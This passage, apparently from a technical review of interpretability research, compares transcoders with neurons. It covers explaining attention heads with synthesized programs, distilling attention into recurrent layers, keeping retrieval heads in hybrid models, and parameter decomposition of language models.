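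The comparison favors the neurons in one respect, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce the KL divergence, whereas researchers normally train transcoders only on reconstruction and sparsity. The test would be fairer if the transcoders got a similar amount of training on KL. The neurons' advantage didn't extend to tracing circuits. With 10 to 100 active units per token, they left more of the influence on the answer unexplained than Google's transcoders for Gemma did.

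Transcoders represent very specific concepts better than neurons do. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the unit whose activity best predicted the phrase, then looked at the text that activated it most strongly. With a Gemma 3 4B transcoder, that text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while with neurons it almost never did. How the transcoder was trained matters a lot. A standard TopK transcoder on Qwen3 4B reached only 2.6%, and a version trained to work at several widths at once reached 21.7%.

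On 113 classification tasks involving broader concepts, such as the language or sentiment of a text, the best single neuron was on average at least as good as the best transcoder feature in every model tested. Neurons are also easier to interpret at their strongest activations than across their whole range. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model examples that activate each of two units, and asked which unit a new example belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when all the examples came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range. Much of the polysemanticity that motivated transcoders is therefore in the weaker activations.

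### From the same outputs to the same features

Training a copy to match a layer's outputs doesn't always recover the layer's features, even in what should be the easiest case, where the copy has the same architecture and width and no sparsity penalty. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained such copies of an MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B, along with narrower ones. The full-width copy explained 97.7% of the variance in the layer's output, but 27% of the original neurons had no close match in it. The narrowest copy, with an eighth of the width, still explained about 85% of the variance, though less than 1% of the neurons had a match. A full-width copy could match the layer perfectly, but ordinary training doesn't find that solution, as Stanton and colleagues also saw with whole networks.

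A narrower copy can approximate a neuron's effect without having a matching unit. For example, one neuron in the original layer responds to an opening bracket that begins an aside. The quarter-width copy has no equivalent, but its units that respond to dashes, commas and digits each push the output in roughly the right direction in the same contexts, and their combined effect resembles the missing neuron's.

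Matching the layer's outputs on the same inputs is therefore not reliable evidence that the sparse copy has the same features as the layer. Many different sets of units can produce nearly the same output, and the sparsity penalty selects a set with few active units, whether or not the original layer works that way. Researchers need separate evidence that a feature is real. They can check whether it recurs with new starting weights, whether it responds to small changes in the input as the layer does, and whether changing it in the original model has the predicted effect. Recurrence alone isn't enough, since a memorizing feature like Olah's could appear in every run that uses the same repeated data.

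A feature can also be useful without matching any single neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and none of them responds only to "red". One also responds to "transparent", another to colors in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". A transcoder contained features that respond specifically to "red", and a weighted sum of four neurons reproduced one of their decoder vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.85. This is consistent with the neurons representing "red" jointly, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far this combination functions as a unit in the model.

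One recommendation for training a transcoder is to make it at least four times as wide as the layer and compare it with the layer's 64 or so most active neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. If the neurons explain the behavior equally well, they are the better choice, because they are part of the model and can't be artifacts of training a copy.

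## Replacing attention heads with programs or cheaper layers

Transcoders can't explain why an attention head attends where it does, but a program that computes the head's attention pattern directly from the text might. Engineers also replace heads with recurrent layers, which process long texts with less compute. Nobody can read a recurrent layer like a program, but the tasks it fails at are a clue to what the original heads did.

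### Writing a program for each head

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, produced programs for all 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the model on stories from TinyStories and record the head's attention patterns. Each pattern is a table with one row per token, giving the weight that this token places on every other token.
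2. Give a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of the strongest weights and ask for a Python function that computes the pattern from the text.
3. Compare the function's patterns with the real ones, send back the best and worst examples, and ask for one revision.
4. Keep the version that does better on new stories.
5. Test every head against all the programs written for its model, and assign it the one that fits best.

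The language model cost about $150 to run. Hayes and colleagues score a program by intersection over union (IoU), which divides the overlap between two patterns by their combined extent. If $A$ is the head's pattern and $\hat{A}$ is the program's,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{ij} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{ij} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

For example, take a text of two tokens. The first can attend only to itself. The second places 0.3 of its attention on the first token and 0.7 on itself, but the program splits it evenly:

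$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding up the smaller value at each position gives 1.8, and adding up the larger gives 2.2, so the IoU is 1.8/2.2, or about 0.82. Since each row adds up to 1, the program has placed 1.8 out of 2, or 90%, of the attention correctly. In general, a program that places a share $s$ of the attention correctly has an IoU of $s/(2-s)$.

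The average IoU with the best program for each head was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama, which means the programs placed roughly 82%, 85% and 88% of the attention correctly. An appendix gives lower averages for the first two models, 61% and 67%. BERT's heads were the hardest to fit, perhaps because they can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

The best program for a head was usually one that the language model had written for a different head. Only about six of GPT-2's 144 heads and one of TinyLlama's 704 were best described by their own program. In TinyLlama, programs had an average IoU of only 28% with the heads they were written for, so the language model was poor at inferring what a particular head does from examples. The method works because many heads have similar patterns, so a large enough collection of programs usually contains one that fits.

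A program can also have a high IoU and still miss the most important part of a pattern. Many heads place most of their attention on the first token when they have nothing to copy, which is known as an attention sink. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of a token's attention on the first token and 0.1 on a name that it copies. A program that always attends to the first token has an IoU of 0.82 on this row, the same as in the example above, but misses the attention to the name.

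### What the controls show

Hayes and colleagues tested the programs by replacing the heads' attention patterns with the ones the programs produced. They started with the heads that had the highest IoU and didn't retrain anything. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity on the stories by as little as 16%, an increase of about 0.15 in the loss. Each head kept its original value and output matrices, so the programs explain at most where these heads attend, not what they copy.

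In one control, they sorted the programs into six categories, such as those that attend to the first token, and gave each head a random program from the wrong category. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. The categories overlapped more than they had intended, so some of the "wrong" programs may have been close to the right ones, which would make the control too mild. A more serious problem is that wrong patterns did much more damage than deleting the heads, because a head with the wrong pattern still writes to the residual stream but copies information from the wrong tokens. The control therefore shows that a wrong pattern is harmful, but not that the original head was useful.

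Deleting the heads is a better control. In GPT-2 and Llama, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs did, regardless of the number of heads. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable for roughly the first quarter of the heads. Hayes and colleagues suspect that most of these are attention sinks that the model hardly needs. A program can describe such a head accurately, but a successful replacement is little evidence that it does, because almost any replacement that adds nothing harmful would work as well.

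The models also kept most of their accuracy on six sets of multiple-choice questions when programs replaced 30–40% of their heads. Hayes and colleagues conclude that programs can almost completely capture what these heads do. But accuracy was nearly the same when they deleted the heads instead, up to about half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Answering the questions evidently doesn't depend much on these heads, so the accuracy results can't show whether the programs capture what the heads do. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama are better evidence. It would also help to compare the chosen programs with a baseline that gives every head the same simple program, such as "attend to the first token".

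### Distilling attention into a recurrent layer

Attention becomes expensive in long texts because each token has to be compared with every earlier one, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. The model must also store keys and values for all the earlier tokens. A state-space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it at each token. In a simplified form of one such design, Mamba-2,

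$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t \cdot h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is one number from the input at token $t$, $h_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. The number $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old state to keep, and the vectors $B_t$ and $C_t$ determine what the layer writes to the state and reads from it. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \big(C_t \cdot B_s\big)\,\alpha_{s+1}\cdots\alpha_t\; x_s$$

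The output is a weighted sum of the earlier inputs, as in attention. $C_t$ acts like a query and $B_s$ like a key, but the product of the $\alpha$ values shrinks the weights of older inputs. If $\alpha$ is always 0.9, an input from ten tokens ago keeps about 35% of its original weight. The table of all these weights is the layer's mixing matrix, which for an attention head is the attention pattern.

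Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, used this similarity in a distillation method called MOHAWK, which has three stages:

1. Match the mixing matrices. Each recurrent head learns to reproduce the attention pattern of the head it will replace.
2. Match the hidden states. Each recurrent block, including its input and output matrices, learns to reproduce the output of the teacher's attention block.
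3. Match the outputs. The engineer copies the teacher's remaining weights, including the MLP layers, into the student and trains the whole student on soft targets.

In the first two stages, every student layer receives the teacher's activations as its input, so the layers can train in parallel and an error in one doesn't affect the next. Each recurrent head replaces a particular attention head, so there is no need to search for pairs of heads.

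The teacher was Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers. The three stages used 80 million, 160 million and 2.76 billion tokens. The recurrent student averaged 62.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 64.9% for the teacher. A Mamba-2 model of similar size averaged 59.6%, although its developers had trained it on 315 billion tokens.

Bick and colleagues tested what each stage contributes by leaving some stages out while keeping the total at 5 billion tokens. They also tested students that kept four of the teacher's attention layers, and students with the teacher's exact architecture whose attention layers started from random weights. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

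| Stages used | All recurrent | Four attention layers kept | Teacher's architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states only | 53.3 | 58.1 | 63.1 |
| Outputs only | 54.5 | 60.4 | 59.9 |
| Hidden states, then outputs | 62.3 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| All three | 62.7 | 64.0 | 64.9 |

Matching hidden states before outputs raised the recurrent student's accuracy by 7.8 points, while matching the mixing matrices before that added less than a point. Hidden-layer matching had almost no effect in ordinary pretraining. It probably helps more here because the recurrent student receives the teacher's MLP layers, which only work well if the new layers supply similar inputs.

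A student with the teacher's architecture could match the teacher perfectly, but it reached only 59.9% when it learned from outputs alone (last column), so the difficulty isn't only that recurrent layers can't represent attention. Two layers can have similar outputs but different mixing matrices. Early in the second stage, the students' matrices moved away from the teacher's attention patterns while their outputs got closer to the teacher's.

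### The heads that recurrent layers fail to copy

These benchmarks mostly test general knowledge and common sense. Recurrent students do much worse at finding a particular item in the input text. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, traced much of this weakness to a few heads. They distilled each attention layer of Llama 3.1 8B into a recurrent layer separately, then combined the layers without training the whole network together. The student scored 64% on knowledge tasks, close to the teacher's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where the teacher scored 67% and guessing would give 25%.

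They then put the teacher's original layers back one at a time. Most had little effect or made the student worse, but restoring layer 17 raised the student's MMLU score to 50%. Restoring only head L17H24 in that layer raised the score to 44%, and adding head L17H27 raised it to 50%. Nothing was retrained, so the gain must come from what these heads do in the existing network.

Their attention patterns suggest an explanation. A "gather" head in layer 16 collects information about each answer option at the line break that follows it. L17H24, an "aggregate" head, then attends from the end of the prompt to those line breaks, with most weight on the one after the right answer. This lets the model output that answer's letter. The recurrent heads work similarly, but they spread their attention over neighboring tokens, so they copy information less precisely.

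Bick and colleagues also report that disabling a single head can reduce a pruned model's MMLU accuracy from 66% to 25%. They had already removed the layers after layer 17 and all but one head in each of layers 16 and 17. The intact model has other heads that can partly compensate for a missing one. When the intact model had to look up a number in a list of 20 word-number pairs, removing the gather head reduced its accuracy from 85.6% to 76%, and removing the aggregate head reduced it to 62%.

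### Keeping only the retrieval heads

If recurrent layers fail mainly at retrieval, an engineer can keep the attention heads that perform retrieval and replace the rest. Bick, Xing and Gu tested this in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (February 2026), with Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B as teachers. They ablated each of the teacher's heads in turn and measured how much worse the teacher became at looking up values in a list. They kept the heads with the largest effects and replaced the others with recurrent heads. Then they trained the hybrid to match the teacher's hidden states and outputs, as in MOHAWK, using 12 billion tokens in total.

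The table gives the Llama student's average score as a percentage of its teacher's. The retrieval-heavy group includes MMLU, mathematics problems, two other benchmarks and the lookup task used to choose the heads. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, leaves out the lookup task.

| Attention heads kept | Knowledge tasks | Retrieval-heavy tasks | Retrieval-heavy, without lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
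| 0 | 101.4 | 49.2 | 65.5 |
| 5 | 100.1 | 88.3 | 87.2 |
| 10 | 101.3 | 95.0 | 92.7 |
| 20 | 101.9 | 95.8 | 93.9 |
| 512 (all) | 103.0 | 98.2 | 97.4 |

Giving the recurrent student ten attention heads, or 2% of the total, closes most of the performance gap with its teacher. The lookup task inflates the overall improvement, because accuracy on it rises from 13% to 99%, but the other tasks also improve substantially. With ten heads, the Qwen student reached 96.4% of its teacher's score on the whole group of tasks and 95.0% without the lookup task.

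The choice of heads matters more than their number. When Bick and colleagues instead kept four whole attention layers (128 heads), the Llama student scored 89% to 98% on the retrieval-heavy tasks, and with three layers (96 heads) it scored 82% to 96%, depending on which layers they kept. Comparing the ten chosen heads with ten random ones would test the ranking more directly.

Keeping fewer heads also saves memory. For a text of 4,096 tokens, Bick and colleagues calculate that their student needs 11.0 MB to store its state and the keys and values of earlier tokens. A student with four whole attention layers needs 35.8 MB, one with eight needs 69.2 MB, and the teacher needs 134.2 MB. Bick and colleagues say their student uses five to six times less memory than similar hybrids, but at this length it uses only 3.3 times less than the student with four whole attention layers.

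These figures also assume a smaller recurrent state than the one used for the 95% score. The next table shows how the number of state dimensions affects memory and accuracy. The first two memory figures are calculated from Bick and colleagues' formula.

| Llama student | Retrieval-heavy score | Memory at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 heads, 64 state dimensions | 95.0% | 14.6 MB |
| 20 heads, 8 state dimensions | 90.0% | 21.5 MB |
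| 10 heads, 8 state dimensions | – | 11.0 MB |
| 4 attention layers, 64 state dimensions | 89–98% | 35.8 MB |

Reaching the 95% score should therefore take 14.6 MB, still about two-fifths of what the student with four attention layers needs. The saving disappears for short texts, because the state takes up most of the memory. At 128 tokens, the student with ten heads and the larger state needs about 4.4 MB, compared with 4.1 MB for the one with four attention layers.

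Bick and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may spread retrieval over more heads. Heads that matter for other kinds of retrieval, such as combining facts from several places, may not show up on the lookup task. Ranking heads by removing one at a time underestimates the importance of any head whose work other heads can take over.

Some retrieval moved from the attention heads to the recurrent heads. In a student that kept 20 attention heads and had 492 recurrent heads, removing any one of 11 attention heads or five recurrent heads reduced lookup accuracy below 70%. Removing one of those five recurrent heads reduced it to below 2%.

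A successful student is therefore weaker evidence about the original heads than a successful program is. Training on the teacher's outputs can change the whole student, so other parts may compensate for what the recurrent heads do badly. The results show that a model can do these tasks with only a few attention heads, but not that each recurrent head does the same job as the head it replaced. Swapping single heads without retraining, as in the MMLU experiment, is a better test of what a particular head contributes.

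### Simplified heads that fail on new data

A substitute can also work well without retraining and still be wrong about unfamiliar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied this with small transformers trained on nested brackets, such as "([]){}". The brackets came in 20 types and were nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Each model had two layers with one head per layer. The first head helped compute each position's nesting depth, and the second used this depth to find that opening bracket.

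Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head's queries and keys by keeping only the directions in which they varied most. With just four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on arrangements of brackets that had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original was almost always right, but the simplified model often made different predictions. The simplification kept enough information to tell odd depths from even ones, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed for harder cases.

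Another simplification led to the opposite mistake, overestimating how well the original model copes with deep nesting. Friedman and colleagues changed the second head so that it placed all its attention on the single token with the highest score. The simplified model matched the original well on new arrangements of brackets with familiar depths. When the brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better.

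Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in somewhat larger models, which had four layers with four heads each and were trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. They simplified one head at a time, reducing its queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16, and measured how often the model still made the same prediction in cases where the original had been right. The predictions generally matched less often on programming languages that the model had not seen in training.

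The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code or close a bracket. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on a new language. That head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The gap was smaller for spaces and common keywords, probably because nearby text makes them easy to predict. There was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar inputs don't always expose a poor simplification.

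These experiments simplified the heads' own computations instead of replacing them with programs, but programs could have the same problem. A program that attends to the previous token may describe a head well on simple stories but miss what the head does in computer code, where names recur over long distances. Hayes and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that were new to the programs, but such questions are a weak test when deleting the same heads makes little difference. A better test would compare the programs' attention patterns with the heads' own on several kinds of text, including examples where deleting the head changes the prediction. Researchers should also report results for each head, because a good average can hide failures on a few important heads.

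### Computations that span several heads

Explaining one head at a time assumes that each head does a separate job. Recent work on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simple pieces, suggests that this is often wrong. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and six heads in each layer. They wrote each weight matrix $W$ as

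$$W = \Delta + \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece $u_c v_c^\top$ measures how strongly the input points in the direction $v_c$ and writes a proportional amount of $u_c$. The remainder, $\Delta$, makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. All the pieces come from the layer's own weights, whereas a transcoder is a separate module that imitates the layer.

A second network estimates how much each piece matters on a given input, with a score $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training keeps these scores as low as possible while requiring the model's predictions to stay almost the same when each piece is multiplied by any number between $g_c$ and 1. Removing all or part of a piece with a score of 0 should therefore barely change the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues can't test every combination of these multipliers, so they choose some at random and search for others that change the predictions most.

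Testing many combinations of removals reveals pieces whose effects cancel. If one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Both pieces must therefore count as important.

Most of the pieces in the attention layers were spread over several heads. A layer's query matrix contains the query matrices of all its heads, so one piece can affect the queries of several heads. In the second layer, for example, one query piece and one key piece together make tokens attend to those just before them. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed this query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece had no noticeable effect on this attention.

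One head can also contribute to several behaviors. The head that attends most to the previous token places only about 60% of its attention there. It also helps direct attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks, using the same query piece with a different key piece. A program for this head would have to describe a mixture of both behaviors, and it wouldn't show that other heads share them. Shared computations might help explain why Hayes and colleagues' programs so often fit heads they weren't written for, although two heads can have similar patterns for unrelated reasons.

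Heads can still be useful units of analysis. Bushnaq and colleagues found weak evidence that the heads that help attend to the previous token copy mostly different information from it, so a job that looks shared in the attention patterns may be divided in the value and output matrices. Some pieces are also concentrated in one or two heads. For example, one query piece that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" acts mainly in one head, with a smaller effect in a second.

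The decomposition is only an approximate account of the model. The original model's loss was 2.71, and it rose to 2.94 when Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces with importance scores above zero. The higher loss is about what the original had after 12% of its training. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces also distort the model's predictions badly. After a 20-step search for harmful combinations, the KL divergence from the original's predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every combination, but the longer search shows that a low importance score doesn't guarantee that a piece is irrelevant.

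In a forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the developers acknowledges that the method would struggle to separate circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token. The two pieces that direct attention to recent tokens are active on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens, so each might combine several functions. Removing the query piece from one head at a time and measuring the effect on different kinds of predictions would show whether those heads perform one function together or several separate ones.
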